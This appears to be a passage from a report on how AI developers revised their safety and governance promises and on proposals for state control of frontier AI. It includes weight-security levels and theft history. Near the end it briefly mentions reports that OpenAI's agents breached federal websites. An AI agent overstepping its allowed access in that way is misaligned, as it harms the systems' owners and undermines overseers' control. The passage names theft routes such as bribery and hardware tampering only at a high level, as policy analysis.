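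The affair was more complicated than a defeat of safety by profit. A law firm that reviewed it for the new board concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their powers, that trust between them and Altman had broken down, and that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. The directors also handled the dismissal badly by asking hundreds of people to accept a drastic decision without explaining it.

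The episode is still the best evidence about this kind of safeguard. The directors had the legal right to put the mission above the business, but the researchers could quit and Microsoft could hire them. A board that wants to stop a frontier developer needs the support of the company's staff, or at least needs them to have no better job offers.

### The 2025 restructuring and Musk's lawsuit

At the end of 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation that the non-profit would no longer control. Investors had a strong interest in the change, and SoftBank could reduce its contribution to a $40 billion funding round if OpenAI failed to restructure by the end of 2025. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and operates in California. The attorneys general of both states, who supervise charities there, investigated. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped the plan to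 end the non-profit's control.

OpenAI completed a revised version of the restructuring that October. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the new corporation's directors. Microsoft held about 27 percent. The restructuring also removed the caps on returns. The attorneys general let it proceed in exchange for commitments that OpenAI had not previously made in an enforceable form. On questions of safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, and a committee of the Foundation can halt a release.

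OpenAI tried to remove the control it had presented as the guarantee of its mission, and kept it because two public officials had the legal power to object. This history counts against both the company's harshest critics and its defenders.

Changes in wording have attracted more attention than they deserve. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the word "safely" disappeared. Willison (2026) compared the versions year by year in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* and found that in 2024 OpenAI cut its statement from several sentences to one about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. But the Charter had stated the mission in nearly those words since 2018. Copies of the founding announcement also differ slightly on how broadly AI should spread. The copy in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reads "as is possible safely", while OpenAI's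 page now reads "as possible".

The promise to help a rival matters more, and its status is unclear. In April 2026 Altman published a new set of principles that omitted it, and Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a rival. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* describes a shift from long-term risk towards prosperity and the distribution of power. Yet the Charter, including the promise, was still on OpenAI's website in June. OpenAI has neither withdrawn the promise nor explained how it would apply now that Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded for the sake of safety, is at least level with it.

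Musk, who helped found and fund OpenAI, asked a court to decide whether the company had betrayed its purpose. He sought $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring, according to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. In May 2026 a nine-person jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, so it never considered whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust. The judge accepted the finding and dismissed the claims.

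Musk promised to appeal. According to Mondaq's account of the proceedings, by late summer he had not filed a notice of appeal, and the judge had not entered the separate judgment that would let him appeal before the rest of the case ends. The remaining claims concern competition law, chiefly OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft, and a mediator is trying to settle the whole dispute. The court may therefore never rule on how far a charity that develops AI can go in turning itself into a business.

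A stock market listing may be the next test of OpenAI's commitment to its mission. The company expects to list as early as 2027, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). A critic of OpenAI's structure told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement should the structure depress its share price.

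### DeepMind inside Google

DeepMind's founders obtained two conditions when they sold the London company to Google in 2014 for a reported £400 million, according to press accounts and later remarks by DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Google would not use DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence purposes, and an ethics board would oversee the technology. The Economist's magazine *1843* reported in 2019 that a separate agreement would give such a board control over any AGI that DeepMind created. Google never named the board's members. The agreement has stayed private, so outsiders cannot tell what it required or whether it is still in force.

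The founders then spent years asking for more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that they had sought a legal structure like those non-profits use, so that no single company would control a very powerful AI. Google refused, and Hassabis told his staff that year that the talks were over. Google was funding DeepMind, and Google's parent company had recently forgiven about £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory.

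In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract under which the company's software analysed drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and published principles ruling out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. Only Google could enforce these principles, although its employees had shown that they could put pressure on the company if it broke them.

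Google dropped both exclusions in February 2025. In a blog post defending the new principles, Hassabis and a colleague, James Manyika, described a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead it, with companies and governments working together on AI that supports national security. Hassabis had sought the 2014 ban, so one can read the post as him giving in to his employer. Or he may have changed his mind, as many people did after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Google had adopted the exclusions under pressure from its staff, and it ended them without a vote, a hearing or any outsider's consent.

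### Anthropic's trust and its shareholders

Anthropic's founders had seen OpenAI's structure from the inside, and they chose a different one. They made the company a Delaware public benefit corporation, whose directors may pursue a stated mission as well as shareholders' returns. Its stated purpose is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", as quoted in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

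By itself this form is a weak constraint. Directors must balance the mission against other interests, and courts rarely second-guess an honest balance. Members of the public cannot sue if the directors neglect the mission. Delaware law reserves that right for shareholders who own at least 2 percent of the company or, if its shares trade on a stock exchange, at least $2 million worth. As a side effect, Anthropic's listing put the right to sue within reach of many more investors, who now need $2 million of shares rather than a 2 percent stake costing tens of billions of dollars.

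Anthropic's founders added the Long-Term Benefit Trust to protect the company's mission. In 2023, Anthropic described it as five people with no financial stake in the company, who would choose a growing share of its directors and eventually a majority. The trustees choose their own successors. They hold a special class of stock that pays nothing and has few voting rights beyond electing directors. They cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but the directors they appoint can.

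The Trust gained the right to fill four of the board's seven seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, reports that one of the four was empty in October 2026. That left three directors from the Trust and three from shareholders. One of the shareholders' directors was the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who was entitled to break a tie. The Trust could therefore have lost a vote to the chief executive it was supposed to supervise, despite its right to appoint a majority of the board.

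The terms changed again with the listing. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which registered its shares for sale, confirms that the Trust elects a majority of the board. But it also gives a company owned by the seven founders a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors, though the founders together own only about a tenth of Anthropic. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the special share.

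Outsiders disagree about who has final authority over Anthropic. In June, Fortune described a paper that preferred Anthropic's arrangement to OpenAI's but noted that a supermajority of investors could terminate the Trust. The LessWrong post reports no such power in the company's certificate of incorporation and supposes that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the registration document, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If he is right, the arrangement would correct the weakness that OpenAI's crisis exposed, because the people who could wreck the company by leaving also have formal power. But the Trust would be unable to restrain the founders when the staff support them, as happened at OpenAI.

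Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but he thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Its chair, Neil Buddy Shah, comes from global health, and Anthropic recently announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, who led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis. The board's safety and risk committee consists of the head of the drug company Novartis and a former Trump White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Such people know how institutions fail and are secure enough to annoy a chief executive. But they depend on what Anthropic's staff tell them when judging whether a model is too dangerous to release.

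Anthropic's listing on 19 November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that some investors might pay less because of the company's public purpose. The prospectus warned that the mission could lead the company to delay or abandon opportunities. Investors still paid $83 a share, above the planned range, and the price rose 17 percent on the first day. They may admire the mission, think it is good for business, or doubt that it will ever cost them much.

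The founders' votes protect Anthropic from shareholders who might want a less cautious company, but not from its financial obligations. Mowshowitz puts its commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion, far more than the $131 billion it has on hand. In 2015 OpenAI said that being free of financial obligations let it concentrate on the public good. Whoever appoints its directors, Anthropic has to keep selling more powerful models to meet its commitments.

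### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic made its most concrete safety promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. The company sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the levels laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. A model that could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe would belong to level 3 and need stronger protection against theft and misuse. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever its models' abilities required stronger protection than it had ready.

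Outsiders can notice a breach of a conditional promise like this more easily than a breach of a general commitment to be careful, because it specifies in advance what the company will test and what follows from the result. Anthropic hoped that competitors would copy the idea and governments would turn it into law. OpenAI and Google published comparable policies within a year, though with weaker commitments to stop.

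The policy shaped Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company applied level 3 protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon. It added filters to block such requests and tightened the security of the weights. But about a week earlier, it had narrowed the level 3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by some employees with access to the weights. Anthropic considered that risk small, but critics objected that it had loosened the standard shortly before having to meet it.

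Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the pledge to pause. Anthropic now publishes safety goals and regular risk reports, and separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It would hold back a model only if it believed it led the race and saw a material risk of catastrophe. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time that it would help nobody if Anthropic stopped training while competitors raced ahead.

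The anonymous blog Parallax lists further reasons: the thresholds had proved ambiguous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the strictest requirements needed coordination across the industry. According to the blog, Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, also told colleagues that the hard stop put pressure on teams to play down what their models could do. An anonymous blog is a weak source for internal conversations, but the explanation is plausible, since an engineer who reports that a model has crossed a threshold may halt the whole company's work.

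Anthropic's board approved the policy and could amend it after consulting the Trust. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and explain material changes. The law makes it riskier for a company to break a promise quietly, but still allows it to replace a strict promise with a looser one if it does so publicly.

Anthropic has since repeated the reasoning behind version 3.0 to investors. In September, Amodei called for the industry to "pace the frontier". Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic, in the registration document, accepts outside evaluators working inside the company but makes any slowdown depend on the rest of the industry.

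### xAI and Safe Superintelligence

Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a public benefit corporation in Nevada. CNBC reported in 2025 that the company had given up that status by May 2024, after about a year, while Musk was suing OpenAI over its own change of corporate structure. Few people noticed at the time. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, as the Miami Herald noted shortly before SpaceX listed in June 2026.

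Sutskever took the opposite approach when he co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. The company announced that its only product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would sell nothing before then, so that commercial pressure would not rush the work. On that basis, it raised about $3 billion within a year. But in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said the company might release systems gradually after all, partly because people need to see powerful AI to prepare for it. The original promise was a business plan, so only the founders and their investors can hold the company to it.

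### Promises and their enforcers

| Promise | Who could enforce it | State at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2015: a non-profit with no need for returns | Its board; two state attorneys general | A foundation controls a profit-making corporation |
| OpenAI, 2018: stop competing and help a safer rival | OpenAI alone | In the Charter in June 2026; missing from the April 2026 principles |
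| OpenAI, 2019: capped returns | The non-profit's board | Ended in October 2025 |
| DeepMind, 2014: no military use, an ethics board | Unclear, because the terms are private | No public sign that the board functions |
| Google, 2018: no AI for weapons | Google alone | Dropped in February 2025 |
| Anthropic, 2021: public benefit corporation | Shareholders with a large enough stake | In force |
| Anthropic, 2023: a trust that elects most directors | The trustees | In force, but founders and employees may be able to overrule it |
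| Anthropic, 2023: pause if protections fall behind | Anthropic's board | Dropped in February 2026 |
| xAI, 2023: public benefit corporation | Shareholders | Given up by May 2024 |

### Did the promises give way, or did the companies revise them sensibly?

The timing fits the sceptical reading, since almost every important revision removed a limit that was about to hurt the company commercially. OpenAI accepted investors when it needed computing power, and removed the caps on their returns when a much larger sum depended on it. Google ended its ban on weapons work when AI had become a large part of the market for defence contracts. Anthropic kept its pledge to pause while its models were comparatively weak, and dropped it about six weeks before announcing Mythos Preview, a model whose hacking ability it considered too dangerous for general release.

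Defenders can fairly reply that some of the original promises were poor ones. A company that keeps a pledge to stop alone may only hand the lead to a developer that promised nothing, which is the outcome the founders wanted to avoid. The cap on returns would have kept OpenAI from raising as much money as its rivals. Companies also still forgo revenue. Anthropic restricts its strongest cyber models to customers it has verified, it lost Pentagon business over its limits on military use, and it interrupted some of its training in 2026.

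This reply defends the revisions better than it defends the companies. If a developer must match its competitors whenever they press ahead, its mission governs its behaviour only when it already leads or would give up little by being cautious. But the original argument justified adding another competitor on the ground that this one would act differently when the risks were greatest. It is also hard to attribute recent restraint to the mission, since OpenAI, which has a quite different structure, also restricted Astra's cyber functions and interrupted training. Fear of lawsuits, embarrassment or government intervention could explain both companies' caution.

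The revisions seem to result more from companies having the power to change their own promises than from bad faith. The attorneys general could not make OpenAI remain a charity in the old sense, but they preserved the non-profit's control against the company's wishes. No outsider had similar power over Google's weapons pledge or Anthropic's pledge to pause. A government deciding how far to rely on a developer's mission should therefore ask who outside the company can object to a change.

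Anthropic could help show which of the two readings is right by testing its 2026 models against the thresholds and safeguards of its earlier policy and publishing the result. If every model would have passed, the old pledge had not constrained the company, and removing it changed little in practice. If any model would have required a pause, the company abandoned the rule just as it began to apply.

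Karnofsky's reported explanation can also be tested. If the hard stop discouraged candour, Anthropic should acknowledge more often in its risk reports since February that a model may have a dangerous ability, and outside evaluators should find fewer abilities that the company missed or understated.

The Trust's record will show whether it has influence only after it disagrees with Anthropic's founders. Nobody outside the company has yet seen it remove a director or force the company to give up a release the founders wanted. The founders may be anticipating its objections, or it may have no influence, and outsiders can't tell which. Publishing the trust agreement would at least show who can dissolve the Trust. The strongest evidence that the mission binds the company would be a release that the Trust's directors stopped, at a cost large enough to appear in the accounts, while a competitor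 went ahead and took the customers.

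## The case for a state project or state ownership

Companies could loosen their safety promises because, in most cases, no outsider had the power to object. State ownership would take that choice away from them. According to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*, OpenAI's Sam Altman said around the start of March 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, that he had long thought a government project "might be better" for building AGI. He did not think one very likely on the current course.

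"Nationalizing AI" can mean different things. A crash programme would put the leading researchers and their computing power under government command to reach AGI before rival countries. A public developer would build models for government and public use while private companies carried on as before. Public shareholding would give citizens part of the companies' profits and, in some versions, a say in their decisions. Most of the security arguments concern the crash programme, but the bills and negotiations of 2026 were mostly about public shareholding.

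### Aschenbrenner's "Project"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a crash programme in June 2024 in a book-length essay, *Situational Awareness*. He presents "the Project" mainly as a forecast: the American government will take charge of AI by 2027 or 2028, whatever anyone recommends. But he also thinks the alternatives are worse, and his reasons build on one another:

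1. The computing power used in training and the efficiency of training methods each grow about threefold a year. If that continues, AI could do the work of an AI researcher by about 2027.
2. A developer could then set a vast number of copies of that AI to work on its successors and compress a decade of progress into a year or less. The result would be superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person.
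3. A country with superintelligence could develop weapons and break into networks so well that a lead of a year or two might decide a war. Aschenbrenner compares this with the Gulf War of 1991, when American-led forces with better technology destroyed a large Iraqi army at little cost to themselves.
4. The lead disappears if a rival copies the model or learns the methods behind it, and a company with a start-up's security cannot stop a determined intelligence service.
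5. No country would let a chief executive command a nuclear arsenal, so superintelligence also needs a chain of command that answers to elected officials.
6. Companies that are racing each other cannot afford to slow down at the most dangerous stage. A single project with a comfortable lead over China could spend part of that lead on safety.

Faster, Please!'s *AI anxiety and the 3+ confusions of Bernie Sanders* summarizes Aschenbrenner's scenario as a voluntary consortium of laboratories and cloud providers, with the government in charge. Aschenbrenner does not expect the government to confiscate anything, but he thinks the companies would join under some pressure and their core researchers would move to a guarded site.

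Some of these steps are much better supported than others. Progress since 2024 has been fast enough to support the first. The second is still a conjecture, and the third largely depends on it. The fourth and fifth assume far less, because even without a sudden leap to superintelligence, a model that can break into a hardened network is worth stealing, and someone has to decide who may use it. Those two steps could justify strict security and perhaps a government veto over releases. Moving all frontier research into a secure government project would go much further, and the case for it rests on the least certain steps.

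The forecast still has time to come true, but President Trump has rejected its premise, telling TIME in September 2026 that he would not nationalize the leading laboratories (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

### The Commission's recommendation

Five months after Aschenbrenner's essay, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, urged lawmakers to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. This was the first recommendation in its 2024 annual report, which defined AGI as AI at least as good as people across all cognitive domains.

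The Commission's proposal was less dramatic than the name "Manhattan Project" suggests. It wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to give their supplies the Pentagon's highest priority rating. Ownership of the companies would not have changed. The Manhattan Project also relied on industrial contractors, but the army commanded it and the government owned the plants. Critics objected that the report gave little evidence that Beijing was running such a programme, and that the United States might therefore start the race it feared losing.

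Congress has not set up the programme. The nearest thing to it is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 and likewise compared to the Manhattan Project. It combines the computers and data of the Department of Energy's laboratories to speed up scientific research, and it works with AI companies instead of replacing them.

### How a state project might control itself

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, draws on interviews with specialists in AI safety and governance to ask what would make such a project less dangerous. She takes no position on whether the government should run one.

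Technical staff would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever the scale of training grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed any of a list of worrying abilities. Urgent warnings would travel through a channel modelled on CRITIC, which American agencies set up in 1959 to alert the president to a crisis. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such news took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. Employees who objected to a decision could stay anonymous by having a representative argue their case.

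Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to block the training of new models. Internal auditors would check how the project managed its risks, and a separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each stage. Another division would plan for theft of model weights, foreign military threats and attempts by insiders to seize power. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants the leaders to keep the option of quitting the race if the evidence suggests that nobody can build AGI safely.

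A regulator could impose most of these checks on a company from outside, but a state project would have to impose them on itself. Its leaders would be tempted to weaken them for fear that a rival might get ahead, the same reason Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. The board is the most promising part of the design because removing its powers would take an act of Congress. But a president who controlled appointments could fill it with people who never objected.

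### A public developer alongside the companies

*The National Security Case for Public AI* (Sitaraman and Pascal, 2024) proposes that the government own and run parts of the AI supply chain, which the paper divides into hardware, cloud infrastructure, data and models, and applications. The government would build data centres, organise public data, train models for national security and other public purposes, and hire many more technical staff. It would not absorb private developers, but would regulate them much like public utilities.

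The plan would give the government a second supplier. An agency with its own model could keep working if a company withdrew its product or objected to a mission, as happened between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The agency would also employ people who could judge what companies were selling. Sitaraman and Pascal blame years of contracting out for high fees, poor work and a loss of skill inside government. They hope staff attracted by public service would cost less.

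The existing American effort, the National AI Research Resource, is much smaller. It is a pilot that gives researchers access to computing power, data and training. Sitaraman and Pascal complain that it supports few projects and is not truly public, because it depends on private companies' resources.

A government laboratory would struggle to match the frontier because it would be bidding for chips and researchers against companies with far more money to spend on AI. With models a year or two behind, it could still summarise classified documents and check suppliers' claims, but it could not give the armed forces the best available tool for attacking or defending networks. A public developer would also leave the weights of the strongest models on private computers and add a competitor to the race. The case for one rests on the government's independence and expertise, and it would do little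 about the security problem that worries Aschenbrenner.

Other countries have different reasons to want public models. Italy's Five Star Movement called in September for state-run AI so that institutions would not depend on large technology companies. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026) objects that private Italian or European companies could also keep data under national control. But unlike the United States, a country without a leading developer may find that no domestic private company will build such models.

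### Public shares in private companies

Senator Bernie Sanders' *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* argues that because AI learned from everyone's work, a handful of billionaires should not decide its future. His American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time 50 percent tax, paid in stock, on the largest AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) describes a fund with voting shares, seats on the companies' boards and the power to block decisions it considered bad for citizens. Those powers would give the fund much of an owner's control as well as half of the profits. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, argues that the plan would violate the constitutional ban on taking property without compensation.

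Trump is more interested in the money from state ownership than in the control. The same week, he told reporters he would look into "a partnership with the American public" (Buntz, 2026, *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*). When reporters pointed out the overlap with Sanders, Trump replied that his voters' economic views were not far from the senator's.

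OpenAI's Sam Altman first raised the idea of a government stake with the administration in early 2025, according to *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026). The Financial Times reported in July 2026 that he had suggested a 5 percent stake, worth about $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation, if other leading developers gave up the same share. *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026) likens the proposed vehicle to the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests that state's oil wealth. The report called the talks "early conversations" and said a deal might need an act of Congress.

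The government had no known stake in a frontier developer by late November. When asked about shares in the laboratories in his September interview, Trump said "I might", Stan reports. Anthropic and the administration have denied discussing a stake. The government has taken stakes in 41 other companies, according to a Cato Institute count in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The examples CBS News gives include chip makers, mining companies and U.S. Steel, but no frontier developer. Trump has also considered buying into Nvidia.

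Sanders's bill has not passed either, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027. The Washington Free Beacon's *Bernie Sanders Proposes To Seize Half-Ownership of Large AI Firms* dismissed it as posturing when Democrats were in the minority. They have since won control of Congress, which could help a new version get a hearing. It would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

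The financial case depends heavily on timing. Trump told TIME that the Intel stake had made the government about $60 billion. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* values the stake at $61 billion at its peak and roughly $41 billion after a sell-off, still several times what the government paid. AI developers are a riskier investment, and Fortune (2026) and IELP Blog both regard buying into loss-making ones as a bailout. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) agrees with Schneier and Sanders that if taxpayers have to rescue the industry, they should own it afterwards.

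A 5 percent holding would do almost nothing for security, because it would not give the government command of a model or protect the model's weights. But it would create the conflict of interest that Huddleston and DeHaven fear, and the sums could be large. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2 percent of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion.

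### Ackerman's case for seizure

The national-security journalist Spencer Ackerman rejects shares and compensation. In late October, Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argued that a few oligarchs should not hold a weapon of mass destruction. Three days later, Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, clarified that the owners should get nothing, because many readers had thought he wanted a bailout. He sees the issue as one of sovereignty, meaning whether the public or a small group of owners has the final say, and proposes the Defense Production Act of 1950 as the legal means.

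Much of Ackerman's evidence comes from the industry. He cites a senior Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Ackerman considers it nihilistic to keep building something one believes could do that. In an earlier Forever Wars post, *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, he noted that Altman compares AI to the atomic bomb, and concluded that only the state has enough power to match the companies.

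Ackerman is less fair about a bill that Anthropic has drafted. It would let regulators block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of damage. He describes this as permission to harm up to 50 people. But a threshold for blocking a release does not make smaller harms lawful, just as a special law on terrorism does not make other murders lawful.

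Ackerman's argument also contains a tension that he partly sees. He complains that the companies are embedding themselves in the security agencies, which he distrusts, yet seizure under a defence law would hand the models to the executive branch that runs those agencies. He wants the people to win, but that would require some institution between them and the Pentagon, such as the board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes. He also suspects that the industry's warnings may be fraud meant to raise share prices. If they are, the government would be seizing companies with large debts and an overrated product.

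### Public command, a single project and the voters

Ackerman and Aschenbrenner have very different politics, but both believe that a weapon this powerful belongs under public authority. Companies already build bombers and warships without deciding when to use them. Frontier models are harder to classify because the same model can write advertisements, fix bugs in Firefox and attack a power company. A government that took over the weapon would also take over a product that people use at work every day. Public control of the dangerous uses alone might be enough, if officials could separate them from the rest.

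A single project would remove American developers' commercial reason to hurry, but only if it absorbed or stopped every serious competitor. Buying only OpenAI, for example, would leave Google and Anthropic racing each other. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the government could shut out rivals by taking the chips they need, though lawyers dispute whether it has that power. The race with China would continue, and officials given a huge budget to win it would also be under pressure to cut corners.

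Sanders's fund might do more to slow the domestic race than its critics recognize. A shareholder with half the votes in every large developer could press all of their boards to slow down together. Companies have reason to be wary of agreeing to this among themselves, because doing so could break antitrust law. A fund that depended on rising share prices might never use this power, but Altman's 5 percent would not provide it.

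The democratic argument is that voters can remove a government but not a company's founders. November's elections gave this argument some support. The Cato analyst Tad DeHaven told CBS News that the new Democratic majority would certainly examine the federal shareholdings. But voters can only judge what they know about, and the Manhattan Project was so secret that Harry Truman learned its full purpose only after he became president. Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks also warns in Fortune (2026) that a government that directly owned AI could use it for mass surveillance and to enforce political conformity. Elections would be a weak check on a secret project unless members of Congress and independent inspectors could see inside it.

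### Guarding the weights

The strongest practical argument for a state project is that only a state can protect a model from theft by another state. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, identified 38 ways to steal weights, including bribing employees, exploiting software flaws and tampering with hardware before delivery. It also defined five security levels according to the type of attacker each would probably stop.

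| Security level | Attacker | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A crime syndicate or a company insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading intelligence agency on a routine operation | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million |
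| 5 | The same kind of agency on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Reaching the higher security levels makes work less convenient, because a developer has to keep fewer copies of the weights, give fewer people access to them, limit how much data can leave the machines and monitor its own staff. RAND judged that nobody could yet reach level 5 and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. Hastings-Woodhouse cites this judgment as a reason private developers may be unable to secure the weights alone.

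Companies publish little about their defences, so outsiders can only estimate how strong they are. The standard that Anthropic adopted in May 2025 was meant to stop criminal groups and most other attackers, but not states that specifically targeted the company, which puts it at about RAND's level 3. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommended level 2 for several dangerous abilities and levels 3 or 4 for models that could greatly speed up AI research. OpenAI has since tightened its protection for Astra. The leading companies may therefore be around level 3 and moving towards level 4, and none is known to have reached level 5.

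RAND's scale also predates the AI models that attackers can now use. It measured attacks by the people, months and dollars they required, when skilled labour was the main cost. AISI's results on Zero Energy suggest that an attacker with modest resources can now attempt work that used to need a team, although an unmonitored test network is a much easier target than Anthropic. A company that has stayed at the same level since 2024 may therefore be less secure now than it was then.

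The public record of theft from AI developers is short. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, and somebody posted them online about a week later. In January 2026, a federal jury convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of stealing AI trade secrets while he was secretly working with Chinese companies. The files he stole described chips and data-centre software, not model weights. An intelligence service would try to hide a theft, so the lack of any known theft by a state is only weak reassurance.

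### The government's own record with secrets

Governments have tools for protecting secrets that companies lack, though they have still lost some of their most valuable ones. They can vet employees' finances and foreign contacts, share classified warnings, keep systems off the internet and threaten spies with decades in prison.

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union despite the Manhattan Project's guards, censors and fenced town. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely copied that design. Later, Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen spied for Moscow from inside the agencies that were supposed to catch spies. Ames sold the CIA's secrets for nine years, and Hanssen sold the FBI's, on and off, for more than twenty.

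Losses of digital weapons are a closer comparison, because software, like model weights, can be copied without the owner noticing. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools from the National Security Agency. North Korea used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals, and Russia used it in NotPetya, which caused around $10 billion of damage. The CIA also lost a collection of hacking tools at about the same time. Its internal review found that staff had shared administrator passwords, and that the agency might never have noticed the theft if WikiLeaks had not published the tools.

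Vetting also creates a target for hackers. In 2015 the government discovered that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had taken background-check records on more than 21 million people. Security Boulevard's *Senator Sanders Wants to Own AI Companies* (2026) raises the same concern about Sanders's fund, because foreign spies who now have to break into each developer could instead target one board with access to them all. More recently, TIME asked Trump about reports that OpenAI's agents had breached federal websites. The reports reflect poorly on both OpenAI's control over its agents and the government's defences.

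These cases are a biased sample, since secrets that governments keep successfully do not become famous. In a rare disclosure, British intelligence revealed one such secret in 1997. Its mathematicians had invented public-key cryptography, which now protects online payments, in the early 1970s. Good security protected their documents for a quarter of a century, but American academics discovered the same ideas independently and published them by 1977.

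Frontier AI has the same problem on a shorter timescale. If open-weight models are four to six months behind, as Haigh estimates for cyber abilities, then perfectly protecting a model's weights would keep others from doing something similar for only about that long. Aschenbrenner would reply that a state project would also keep its training methods secret, which might widen the gap, and that even a few months could matter during very rapid progress. Both replies are plausible, but such secrecy would require researchers to stop publishing, stop changing employers freely and accept surveillance.

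Many top AI researchers in the United States could not take part in a state project, because security clearances normally require citizenship. According to the think tank MacroPolo, 38 percent of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their undergraduate degrees in China, slightly more than had earned them in the United States. The Manhattan Project could hardly have succeeded without foreign scientists, but one of them, Klaus Fuchs, passed secrets to the Soviet Union. A modern project would have to choose between excluding much of its talent and accepting the security risk that clearances are meant to reduce.

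RAND's finding therefore supports government help more clearly than government ownership. Intelligence agencies could warn a private developer of threats, test its defences and vet its staff, as they already do for companies that build secret aircraft. Those companies have been breached too. In 2016 a Chinese businessman, Su Bin, pleaded guilty to helping hackers steal data on Boeing's C-17 transport plane. The best argument for full state control is that a developer might not be able to maintain level 5 security while selling a model to millions of customers over the internet. A government could afford to run a model that earned nothing, but a company with Anthropic's bills could not.

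### Whether a crash programme would invite sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a crash programme would make the country less safe even if the programme's security were excellent. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI.

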